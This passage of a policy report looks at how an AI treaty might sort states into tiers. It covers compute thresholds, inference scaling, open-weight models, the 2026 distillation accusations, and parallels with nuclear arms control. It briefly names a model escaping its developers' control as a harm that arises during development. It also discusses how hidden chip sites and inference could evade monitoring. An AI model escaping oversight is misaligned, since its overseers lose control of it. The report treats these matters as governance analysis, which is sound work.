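A thousand chips that can finish a run of about 10²⁴ FLOP in a month would need eight years for 10²⁶ FLOP. Finishing the larger run in a month would require 100,000 chips. At $25,000 each, 1,000 chips cost $25 million, which almost any government could afford. They draw about one megawatt, a tenth of the power used by the smallest facility that satellites can reliably detect. A developer willing to wait a year could complete the smaller run with about 80 chips.

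Longer training runs already weaken the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, because a hidden site with 10,000 H100s, close to the limit of detection, could reach it in about ten months. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the same site could train an equally capable model in about a month after two years.

Koopmanschap and Barten call the threshold at which a control measure stops working its "enforcement breaking point". They expect the search for hidden sites to break down first as thresholds fall. Tracking new chips from the factory and supervising declared data centres remain effective at lower thresholds because inspectors deal with each chip individually, whatever the size of the forbidden run, although costs rise as more actors become able to break the rules. If chip tracking worked perfectly from the day the treaty took effect, inspectors would have to search only for chips hidden before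 then. Scher and Thiergart similarly conclude that the amount of monitored compute must grow over time or be large from the start.

### What efficiency does for followers and leaders

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two effects of rising compute efficiency. The access effect lets more developers afford a given level of performance, and the performance effect lets every developer get more from the compute it already has. Their definition of compute efficiency includes cheaper hardware as well as better algorithms, but the same reasoning applies to algorithms alone.

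Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train in 2026, and better methods cut that requirement sixfold each year. Estmark can use 10²⁶ FLOP on a run, Sudland 10²⁵ and Norland 10²⁴, and none of them increases its compute. Estmark has the capability at once, Sudland after 1.3 years and Norland after 2.6. By the time Norland has it, Estmark's runs have an effective compute of 10²⁸ FLOP and may have produced abilities that nobody had in 2026.

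Estmark keeps its lead in this example, since it always has ten times Sudland's effective compute. The lead could even grow. Erben and colleagues report that companies have tended to put their efficiency gains into larger models instead of spending less on compute. If gains are larger for larger runs, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests, Estmark would benefit most. Rapid catch-up by followers would narrow the lead.

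New dangers should therefore appear first in Estmark and spread later to Sudland and Norland. Estmark's experience gives the other parties some warning. In the example, they have a little over a year to prepare defences before a second state has the capability, but they would have less than seven months if the catch-up rate were a factor of 60 a year.

### Lowering the threshold or raising it

A threshold has to fall over time if it is meant to stop known dangers from spreading, and rise if it is meant to single out the leaders. The table starts both kinds at 10²⁶ FLOP and assumes that the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year.

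| Years from now | Constant capability, threefold gains | Constant capability, sixfold gains | Rising with the largest runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²⁷ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ | 1.3 × 10²⁸ |

After two years, the rising threshold is 225 times as high as the falling one if methods improve threefold a year, and 900 times as high if they improve sixfold.

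Koopmanschap and Barten argue for lowering the threshold over time, because a fixed threshold will stop covering the capabilities it was set for. They also suggest studying ways to slow the decline in the compute those capabilities require, such as bans on some research. Such bans would be hard to verify, since research on algorithms needs far less equipment than a frontier training run.

Erben and colleagues argue for raising compute thresholds under the EU AI Act so that they pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, about as many as a regulator could examine properly. Their forecasts of the number of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, for three dates from August 2025 to August 2026, ranged from 25 to 2,007. They would lower the threshold only as a last resort, because doing so would add many older models that have caused no trouble. They also expect society to adapt to some dangers, for instance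 by using AI for defence, which would make a given capability less concerning over time.

Besides moving the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP, Erben and colleagues consider tying it to the largest known training run, for example at a tenth of its size. The threshold would then update automatically, but they note that developers could not plan around a moving number, that the rule would not account for gains in efficiency, and that a leading laboratory could influence the threshold by choosing what to disclose. Under a treaty, a government could announce an unusually large run to raise the threshold above an ally's largest run and so move the ally into the lighter tier. Erben and colleagues prefer reviews twice a year, with a permanent expert office following developments in between.

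The case for raising the threshold depends partly on training compute growing faster than efficiency. If efficiency grew faster, regulators might have to lower the threshold instead. The assumption holds if compute grows four- or fivefold a year and efficiency threefold. It fails under the newer central estimate of sixfold efficiency growth, but the range around that estimate is too wide to settle the question.

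The workload argument is also weaker for a treaty that classifies states, because there are only about 200 countries, compared with thousands of models. Inspectors could treat a state with fifty models above the threshold as one case, at least when deciding its tier. The stronger objection to a falling threshold is that it would eventually stop distinguishing between states. If it reached 10²⁴ FLOP, any country that could rent 1,000 H100s for a month could cross it. The AI Act partly addresses this problem by letting the European Commission designate a dangerous model below the threshold. But an equivalent power in a treaty would let a council move a state up a tier without any measurement, and governments adopt numerical triggers to prevent that.

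Lowering the threshold could also misclassify states that have only older models. Suppose Norland trained its best model in 2026 with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. In 2027, the threshold falls from 10²⁶ to 3.3 × 10²⁵ to reflect threefold gains, and Norland moves up a tier, even though its model is less capable than the ones the treaty was meant to cover. Drafters could avoid this by keeping the threshold at 10²⁶ and converting each run to effective compute based on the year of training. Norland's run would still count as 5 × 10²⁵, while a run of the same size in 2027 would count as 1.5 × 10²⁶.

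The parties would then have to agree on g. Suppose Sudland trains a model with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028. Under the 2024 estimate of threefold gains, its effective compute would be 4.5 × 10²⁵, which would put Sudland in the lighter tier. Under the 2025 estimate of sixfold gains, it would be 1.8 × 10²⁶, which would put Sudland in the stricter tier.

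## What inference-time scaling does to compute triggers

Converting training runs to effective compute accounts for better training methods, but not for what a finished model gains from extra inference compute. With more inference compute, the model can reason for longer, checking its steps and revisiting mistakes. It can also attempt the same task many times, with a person or program picking the best attempt. Or several copies can work at once as agents, each on part of the task.

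Repeated attempts help only if somebody can recognise a good one. Suppose a model breaks into a computer system on one attempt in ten. In twenty attempts, it has an 88 per cent chance of getting in at least once (1 − 0.9²⁰), and the attacker can see which attempt worked. Without such a check, a developer might take the most common answer, but *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) shows that this kind of voting can stop helping early. If a model gets a yes-or-no question right less than half of the time, more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win.

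### Ord's argument against training thresholds

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that inference scaling threatens to break the whole approach of regulating models by training compute. He offers a rule of thumb, counted in orders of magnitude (factors of ten):

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

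A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference would perform like one trained with nearly 10²⁷ FLOP (adding exponents, 24 + 2.8 = 26.8). That is far above the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, but the model's actual training compute would be well below it. To limit the cost, a user could multiply inference by 100,000 for a few important jobs and run everything else as normal.

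Ord concedes that many current techniques reach a plateau beyond which extra inference doesn't help. A model of GPT-4's level might waste most of a 100,000-fold increase in inference compute. But he thinks laboratories are raising these plateaus quickly, and points to OpenAI's o3, which made use of 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model.

### Can inference replace a hundredfold of training?

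*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) repeats a version of this claim, in which a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training might take only 10²⁴ if the model makes up the difference through repeated sampling or longer reasoning. The paper gives no measurement for this. By Ord's rule, cutting training compute a hundredfold would require about 720 times as much inference compute (10^(2 ÷ 0.7)). The rule rests on two older works, one of them about board games, and the range Ord takes from them would put the increase anywhere between 100 and 10,000 times.

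Games provide a clear example of how much inference compute can improve performance. The Go program AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 3,055, about the level of a human professional, when it chose moves directly from its trained network's output without looking ahead. When it ran the same network thousands of times per move to look ahead, its rating was 5,185, far above any human player.

*More compute, more capability*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), offers the closest thing to an exchange rate between inference and training compute for current models. Like METR, it measures time horizons, but for hacking tasks and at an 80 per cent success rate instead of 50. One recent model's horizon was about 40 minutes with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task and about four hours with 50 million. At the smaller budget, the best models' horizons have doubled every 4.7 months, so this sixfold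 gain equals about a year of progress. If a year brings training runs five times as large and methods three times as efficient, using 20 times the inference raised the horizon about as much as 15 times the effective training compute would have. That falls within Ord's range (4.5 to 20 times), though the conversion is rough because a year's progress also includes better post-training.

Other tasks gain much less. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, also from AISI, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models far more tokens than testers normally allow. The table shows the average gain over the usual token budget, or over the upper end of that budget where testers use a range.

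| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Increase | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (hard medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 625 times | 0.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 78 times | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (12 problems) | 1 million | 10 million | 10 times | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.4 times | 1.3 |
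| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 1.9 times | 0.3 |

The medical test came closest to the 720-fold increase that Ord's rule requires, and its scores hardly changed. But all ten models tested on 71 hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying out an attack.

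Returns diminish even there. AISI finds that each doubling of the token budget on cyber tasks adds about the same amount to the success rate, so steady improvement requires exponentially larger budgets. *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial agents on 14 open-ended problems with up to 100 million tokens each, and compared this with starting afresh several times and keeping the best result. The best of ten fresh attempts beats a separate single attempt ten times out of eleven. Some agents at first gained more than this from a tenfold increase in budget, but at the largest budgets all four gained less in the combined results.

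A developer can overcome this slowdown by starting new sessions. On one packing puzzle, Liu and colleagues got better results by splitting 100 million tokens among three sessions than by using them in one long session or ten short ones. This works when a program can score the results, but it may not help if the model never finds the right approach. In *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, a 2026 study of agents that train other models, the agents used extra tokens on the harder tasks to refine their original strategy and did not find a better one.

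More inference compute also does not close large gaps between generations of models. AISI tested seven models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed 1.7 steps on average, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released 18 months later, completed 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 per cent. A gain that large would give GPT-4o one more step. At one step per tenfold increase in tokens, it would need about a hundred million times as many tokens to match Opus 4.6.

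The hundredfold claim is therefore plausible for games, some mathematics and some hacking, but unsupported as a general rule. A proper test at the frontier would compare two models trained with the same methods, one using a hundred times as much training compute as the other. None of these studies does that, and companies seldom publish how much compute they used to train their leading models.

### A second threshold, or a combined one

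Ord suggests keeping a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and adding a lower one, perhaps 10²⁴, for models whose post-training lets them benefit from a lot of inference. The 2026 measurements support his reasoning, because models differ in how much inference they can use before their performance levels off. On FrontierMath, the two oldest of the six models levelled off first, while the later ones generally kept improving.

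But reasoning models are now standard at the leading companies, so the lower threshold would usually be the one that applies. At 10²⁴ FLOP, it would hardly distinguish one state from another. Ord acknowledges that his proposed fix makes the rules more complex and less clear-cut.

Erben and colleagues would count inference that forms part of training toward thresholds aimed at developers, but not inference by a model's users, because that happens downstream. This division is reasonable for a law that regulates companies, since a developer has limited control over what its customers do. It is less convincing for a treaty, because a state can supervise both the developers and the users on its territory.

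Ellis-Mohr and colleagues propose a single measure that includes both kinds of compute:

combined compute = a × log(training compute) + b × log(inference compute)

They don't set the weights a and b. Suppose a treaty uses Ord's weights (a = 1, b = 0.7), measures inference in multiples of a normal budget, and sets its threshold at 26. If Norland's best model took 10²⁵ FLOP to train, it scores 25 in normal use and 26.4 when a customer gives it a hundred times the inference, so the customer's choice of setting would change Norland's tier. Ord objects to combined thresholds because they would depend partly on how people use models, whereas the existing ones pick out dangerous models.

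### What the input indicators still measure

Inference-time scaling makes the size of a state's largest training run less informative, more so than it does other compute indicators. Two states whose best models each took 10²⁵ FLOP to train would rank equally, even if only one had the chips to run its model with a lot of inference compute on many tasks.

Compute stock becomes somewhat more informative, because it limits how many tasks a state can run this way. Suppose Norland has 100,000 chips, each of which produces 1,000 tokens per second in total for the agents it serves, and each agent uses 50 tokens per second:

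100,000 × 1,000 ÷ 50 = 2,000,000 agents

If each task takes a hundred times the computation, Norland can complete only 1 per cent as many tasks in the same time, as if it had 20,000 agents. A state with 1,000 chips would have the equivalent of 200 agents.

The size of a state's chip stock does much less to limit how hard a single task can be. At the same speed, 1,000 chips process a million tokens per second, enough for about 1,700 hacking attempts per day at 50 million tokens each. A state might need a large stock to attack thousands of companies at once, but not to attack one power grid.

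Ord points out that inference is also easier than training to spread over many locations. A stock indicator that counted only large data centres would therefore miss more of a state's capacity as inference became more important. Chip imports become somewhat more informative for the same reason as stock, since states import chips for running models too. But neither indicator counts computation that a state buys from abroad. If a Norlandish ministry pays a company in Estmark to run its agents there, only a user rule would attribute the computation to Norland.

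### Benchmarks need a stated budget

A benchmark trigger can detect gains from inference if the treaty specifies how much inference the test allows. AISI estimates that current frontier models have a hacking horizon of about two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. With an eight-hour threshold, the token budget alone would determine the tier of such a model's home state.

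AISI used the cap of 2.5 million tokens to keep its results comparable. Without the cap, models succeeded too often on the existing tasks for AISI to calculate a horizon. But low budgets hide some of the progress between generations. For models of the past year, the upward trend is about 60 per cent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting results across a range of budgets and comparing models at the same budget. A treaty could use two of these results. The low-budget score would show what a small criminal group could do with the model, and the high-budget score would show what a well-funded government could do. The high-budget score would also give some early warning, because a capability that is expensive today will reach more users as the cost per token falls.

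AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget" by checking whether a larger token budget still lets the model solve harder tasks. A budget defined this way would suit a treaty better than a fixed number of tokens, which would go out of date, but it could be expensive. AISI estimates that an agent needs millions of tokens for a task that takes a person an hour, and billions for one that takes a week.

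Inspectors would also have to agree on how much help the model gets during the test. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points when testers told the model whether each answer was right, and 8.3 when they didn't. Such feedback is realistic for hacking, where an attacker can see whether an attack has worked, but less realistic for designing a biological weapon, where finding out might take months in a laboratory.

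### Triggers based on inference

The law barely addresses inference. Ansari's *Beyond Training* finds that the compute thresholds in the EU AI Act, the revoked US order on AI and the UK's emerging code of practice are all based on training compute and do not cover inference. The limits in the draft treaties likewise apply to training runs or to clusters of chips. The US rule on rented chips comes closer to covering inference, because its threshold depends on how much computing power a Chinese company can access, and that power can run models as well as train them. At the speeds in the Norland example, the rule's limit of roughly 750 H100s would support 15,000 ordinary agents.

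A treaty could require cloud companies to report customers who use more than a set amount of inference, or to cut them off at that amount unless further use is approved. Ansari examines twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and finds that commercial technology already exists for fifteen. Large providers count the tokens in each request, including those used for reasoning, and they identify account holders and cap each one's use.

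These tools work best when the company running the model cooperates. Ansari rates none of the twenty as adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself, the case that would most worry treaty inspectors. In an earlier paper on hardware, Ansari also warns that inspectors may find it harder to tell training from inference as the two grow more alike.

Distinguishing dangerous inference from ordinary commercial use is even harder. Norland's 100,000 chips could process 8.6 trillion tokens a day, and a hacking attempt that used 50 million tokens would be only about 1/170,000 of that. A popular chatbot would therefore set off a trigger based on total volume, but the attack would not.

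A limit on tokens per task would also catch long, legitimate software projects and agents that were merely stuck. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), a study of coding agents, found that accuracy stopped rising in the more expensive runs, while the agents repeatedly viewed and edited material. A careful attacker could avoid the limit by dividing the work among several accounts.

Inspectors could identify more of the dangerous cases by reading users' prompts and models' answers, but few governments would let a foreign body see the private business of millions of people. Without access to this text, a trigger on inference would mostly measure the size of a state's AI industry, which compute stock already measures with less intrusion.

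## Capability obtained through open weights or distillation

Norland's chips limit how many agents it can run, but the model those agents use can come from outside the country. Norland can download an open-weight model, fine-tune it for a particular task, or distill a stronger model into a weaker one. All three cost far less than training a comparable model from scratch.

### What each route takes

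Training Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate. That would take 1,000 H100s more than five months. Anyone who downloads a finished model skips this work. A model with a trillion parameters stored at 8 bits each takes up one terabyte, which a one-gigabit connection can transfer in a little over two hours. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so sixteen of them can hold the model with room to spare. This system would cost $500,000, and a few competent engineers could set it up.

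A state can also rent the computing power. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares the cost of simulated network attacks that each used 100 million tokens. At the developers' advertised prices, an attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, the latter two being Chinese open-weight models. A thousand attempts with V4-Pro would cost about $1,200.

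Fine-tuning needs good examples and people who can choose them. Mediafax's *China își antrenează modelele AI cu răspunsurile ChatGPT* describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages and trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on them. If each example had 2,000 tokens and the researchers trained on the set three times, the training would have taken about 2.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or a little over an hour on sixteen H100s. This was also small-scale distillation, because the answers came from a stronger model.

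Large-scale distillation needs much more data. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models in three campaigns that it attributes to Chinese companies. If each exchange yielded 2,000 tokens at $25 per million, the resulting 32 billion tokens would cost $800,000. A student model that uses 50 billion parameters per token could train on them in under seven hours on 1,000 H100s.

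In distillation, the student model has to be fairly capable already, but developers can download one. Some developers also have the teacher model grade the student's attempts at a task, and producing those attempts takes many more chips. Anthropic argues that extracting a model's capabilities at scale requires advanced chips. Distillation also takes staff. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes specialist workers who prepare the teacher's answers for training and companies that have automated the collection of those answers.

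### How far open-weight models trail

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models lagged the frontier by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model available and identified the last date when the frontier was no better. The test was lenient, because an open model counted as level with a closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of recalculations on resampled benchmark data. When Epoch AI required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the lag was six months. In October 2025, it had found an average lag of three months.

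The true lag may be longer. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, possibly because their developers put more effort into raising public scores. The comparison also leaves out unreleased closed models.

In July 2026, AISI found that open-weight models lagged the best closed models by four to seven months on hacking tasks. GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks as the best closed models released four months earlier. In a 32-step network attack, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a five-month-old model on the short tasks but fell behind a seven-month-old one in the network attack. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because they come from fewer tests. In 2025, it had measured lags of six to ten months.

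AISI cautions that these results do not predict whether open models will repeat the large jump that closed models made in April 2026. Moonshot's next major model, Kimi K3, apparently did not repeat it. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 on a benchmark built from 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. Leading US models averaged 76.2 per cent, while Kimi K3 scored far lower but did better than GLM-5.2, according to The Decoder. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put open models' lag at six to seven months on its cybersecurity index, based on GLM-5.3.

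### Where a capability threshold stops separating states

The general index has been rising by 14 to 15 points a year, so a lag of four months suggests a gap of about five points:

14.5 × (4 ÷ 12) ≈ 4.8

When Epoch AI measured the gap directly, it found an average of 8 points, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 7 to 11. Much of the difference between this and the 5-point figure probably comes from the lenient test, which counts an open model as having caught up even if it scores a few points lower. A lag of six months gives about 7 points, close to the measured gap. A treaty should therefore allow for about 8 points rather than 5.

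If downloaded models count toward a state's capability, every state that can run the best open-weight model will usually meet any threshold more than about eight points below the frontier. In late April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4 on the index and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6. In the earlier example, Sudland's best home-grown model scored 148, just below an absolute threshold of 150. Counting Kimi K2.6 would move Sudland into the stricter tier, along with every other state that had sixteen H100s or the money to rent them.

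An absolute threshold would therefore separate states only briefly. GPT-5 reached a score of 150 in August 2025, and Kimi K2.6 passed it a little over eight months later. After that, no state could credibly give up the capability, because nobody can recall the copies of the weights.

A relative threshold close to the record would exclude downloaded models for longer, but the gap between open and closed models varies because closed models improve in jumps. If the best open model was only as good as GPT-5.5 Pro when Claude Fable 5.2 set the record of 174, it was about 15 points behind, and a threshold 14 points below the record would have excluded it. If it had trailed by the average of 8 points, it would have been well above the threshold. An open model can also be only a few months behind closed models and still score well below the leader. Using another index, *How far behind is open-source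 AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June, level with a closed model only 3.4 months older, while the leading closed model scored 60.

A threshold for hacking has the same problem. If the length of hacking tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as it does at AISI's smaller token budget, a lag of four to seven months means open models could handle tasks 36 to 55 per cent as long as those frontier models can handle. If frontier models can complete two-hour tasks, any state could have a model that completes tasks of 43 to 67 minutes.

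### The accusations of 2026

American companies say that Chinese developers, who make the leading open-weight models, have relied heavily on American models. In February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek in a memo to Congress of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on US laboratories, according to TechInformed. Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts designed to extract the reasoning of its Gemini models. Anthropic then accused three companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect 16 million exchanges with its models. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

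The alleged campaigns grew. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports that Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June to operators affiliated with Alibaba. By September, according to 93.5 The Lloyd, Anthropic was attributing more than 151 million exchanges from May to July to Alibaba and had accused seven Chinese laboratories in all.

The US government supported the companies. In September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA named six Chinese firms that they said had extracted billions of tokens since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). According to CyberScoop, the agencies called distillation the core of the firms' strategy, "not merely a supplement".

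Anthropic based its attributions on internet addresses, payment patterns and account data. It says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched other accounts to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also says MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. OpenAI announced on 30 September that it had disrupted a campaign dating back to July. It found related activity among more than 15,000 users and linked a core group to Moonshot, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*.

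These details make some organised collection likely, and Anthropic says other companies saw the same actors on their own platforms. But Anthropic did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check its account. It also competes with the companies it accuses and supports the export controls that the accusations help to justify. The evidence is weaker for reports in October that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra for their newest models. Those reports came largely from anonymous sources, and IBTimes UK notes that similar outputs alone do not prove that one model learned from another.

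Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation. TechRadar reports that the Chinese embassy in Washington has also rejected the US accusations. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, Chen and Zhang (2026) quote Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who calls distillation a widely used technique and the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". The Straits Times reports that Chinese officials made a similar defence to their US counterparts in July and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft.

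Distillation is legal, and Anthropic itself describes it as a legitimate method that laboratories routinely use on their own models. Anthropic objects to competitors using false accounts to collect its models' answers in breach of its terms. A treaty secretariat could place a state in a tier without settling that dispute, but it would want to know how much capability the student model gained from those answers.

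### How much capability distillation transfers

A clean way to test distillation's effect would be to train the same base model twice with equal compute, once with a teacher model's answers and once without, and compare the two resulting models on tasks those answers don't cover. None of the accusers has published such a comparison for the models in dispute.

The number of exchanges is a poor guide to their effect. If each exchange averaged 2,000 tokens, DeepSeek's 150,000 would total 300 million tokens, about one fifty-thousandth of the text that Meta used to train Llama 3.1. Alibaba's 151 million would total about 2 per cent of that text. Neither set of exchanges could supply most of a model's general knowledge. But a small amount of well-chosen material can greatly improve one skill, as Erben and colleagues' example of the small maths model shows.

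DeepSeek's models give a rough upper limit on how much distillation could have added in one case. OpenAI began investigating possible distillation after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. On Epoch AI's index, DeepSeek-V3, the model on which R1 is based, scores 133, and the May 2025 version of R1 scores 142. DeepSeek's own reinforcement learning contributed to that nine-point gain, so training on answers from American models can explain only part of it. If V3 was also trained on such answers, their total contribution could be larger.

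Distillation also seems to transfer some skills better than others. The Straits Times reports that distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities but can preserve selected skills in smaller systems. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness at exploiting browser flaws. This is plausible because the campaigns Anthropic describes concentrated on reasoning, coding and tool use, and a teacher model that refuses to write attacks provides few examples of them. But Moonshot's limited access to chips could also explain the weakness.

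Companies' choices offer some indirect evidence about distillation's value. *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company's founder barred researchers from distilling rival models and accepted slower progress as a result. The founder evidently thought the technique was valuable, but nobody can say how much faster ByteDance would have progressed with it.

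Anthropic's new safeguards could have provided a better test of how much distillation matters. IBTimes UK reports that, on early evidence, they reduced the data harvested from Claude by 90 to 99 per cent. If the accused laboratories had then slowed down, that would have suggested distillation was important to their progress, but they reportedly turned to OpenAI's models for data instead.

Distillation, however large its contribution, adds to the doubts about ranking states by training compute. Kimi K2.5 scores 148 on the index, while xAI's Grok 4, released six months earlier, scores 147. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that Grok 4 took almost 90 times as much training compute, although it labels the Grok 4 figure speculative. Better algorithms probably explain some of the difference, and Mediafax reports that Chinese industry sources credit them for part of China's progress. Regulators also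 can't confirm that developers haven't used distillation or fine-tuning to get around a compute threshold, because of the lack of independent checks that Ansari describes.

### Which models a treaty should count

Suppose Estmark has 200,000 H100s, and its leading laboratory trains a model that scores above the treaty's capability threshold and publishes the weights. Norland has 110,000 and uses the model for customer service. Sudland has 500 and adapts the model to break into foreign banks. Neither Norland nor Sudland has a model of its own above the threshold. The table shows how four rules would classify the three states.

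| What puts a state in the stricter tier | Estmark | Norland | Sudland |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model developed at home | Stricter | Lighter | Lighter |
| Any model it can run | Stricter | Stricter | Stricter |
| A model it has released | Stricter | Lighter | Lighter |
| Any model it can run, if it also has at least 10,000 H100s | Stricter | Stricter | Lighter |

Sudland is the state doing the damage, and the only rule that catches it puts all three states in the stricter tier.

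Counting models developed at home shows which states could build the next frontier model, but it misses attacks that use foreign models. It also requires a definition of "developed", because Sudland could present a largely new model as a foreign download with minor changes. Drafters could count a modified model as domestic if the additional training used more than a set percentage of the compute used to train the original. But a low threshold would include routine adaptations, while a high one would miss modifications that use little compute but have large effects. A distilled model is easier to classify because the student model was trained at home, even if it learned from a foreign model's outputs.

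A rule that counts every model a state can run would cover attacks with downloaded models, but it would soon put almost every country in the same tier. Inspectors would have no reason to watch Estmark more closely than Sudland, although only Estmark can train a more capable successor. The rule would therefore be poor at preventing harms that arise during development, such as a new model escaping its developers' control.

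Before publication, the releasing state can require its developers to test the model or withhold the weights. AISI warns that after publication, users can remove the safeguards and pass on copies. But a rule based on release misses secret military models, attacks by states that download a model, and anything already published. It also misses closed models whose abilities spread through distillation. A laboratory could avoid the rule by publishing through an affiliate in another country. Some governments would also object to penalising openness, which lets users keep their data private and researchers study the models directly.

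Requiring a minimum stock of chips as well avoids reclassifying states that could run the model only on a small scale. At the speeds in the earlier Norland example, 10,000 chips could run 200,000 agents, enough for a large campaign of fraud or hacking. But Sudland could use its 500 chips to make about 860 hacking attempts a day at 50 million tokens each, and one success against a bank or power grid might do serious harm. The rule would also miss a state that rents chips abroad, unless the treaty counts those chips as the renter's. Once an open model passes the capability threshold, every state meets that half of the test, so the chip count alone decides the tier.

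Counting home-developed models is probably the best of the four for placing states in tiers, because it still separates states after a strong model becomes public. It would leave Sudland in the lighter tier, so the treaty would need to ban such attacks in every tier and require Estmark to test its models before publishing them.

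## Input and capability criteria in nuclear, missile and chemical arms control

Counting the AI models a state has developed itself would classify it by what it has built, as the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) has done since 1970. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states had done so: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other member joins as a non-nuclear-weapon state, promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts international inspection.

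### A test with a closing date

An explosion is a strict capability criterion, because the state has to show that its device works. Other governments can usually detect it from abroad. But because of the treaty's cutoff date, no further state can ever meet the criterion. India exploded a device in May 1974, and its legal position stayed the same. It had never joined the treaty, and it could have joined only as a non-nuclear-weapon state. The same is true of Pakistan, which tested in 1998. India, Pakistan and Israel have "item-specific" agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to Nuclear Engineering International. The agency inspects only the materials and facilities listed in these agreements.

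Governments responded to India's test with export controls. Supplier states agreed on common guidelines for nuclear exports, which the IAEA has published since 1978.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty's cutoff date of 1 January 1967 makes a state's classification easy to verify and almost impossible to manipulate, but the classification does not change when more states acquire nuclear weapons. India first tested a nuclear device in 1974, and 52 years later the treaty still does not count it as a nuclear-weapon state.

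One advantage of the NPT's cutoff date is that a state cannot gain legal status as a nuclear-weapon state by testing a bomb after it. The IAEA explains in its safeguards glossary that the NPT does not require the five nuclear-weapon states to accept inspection. Each has volunteered some civilian facilities, and the agency chooses which of them to inspect. Without a cutoff date, a state could have escaped compulsory inspection by exploding a device.

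An AI treaty would have the same problem if its top tier came with privileges, such as a council seat. It could, for example, reserve the seats for states that had trained a model with 10²⁶ FLOP before 2027. But a closing date would not work for deciding which states to inspect, because a state that reached the frontier in 2028 would stay in the tier with lighter obligations.

### Eight kilograms of plutonium

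The IAEA uses an input criterion, the "significant quantity", to plan its inspections. This is the approximate amount of nuclear material at which the agency can no longer rule out that someone could make a bomb. It is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (at least 20 per cent uranium-235). The agency also estimates that a state would need seven to ten days to turn plutonium metal into bomb components, one to three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium.

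These figures have lasted partly because a bomb needs a critical mass, the smallest amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction. That amount is fixed for a given material and design, and no discovery will make a gram of plutonium enough for a bomb.

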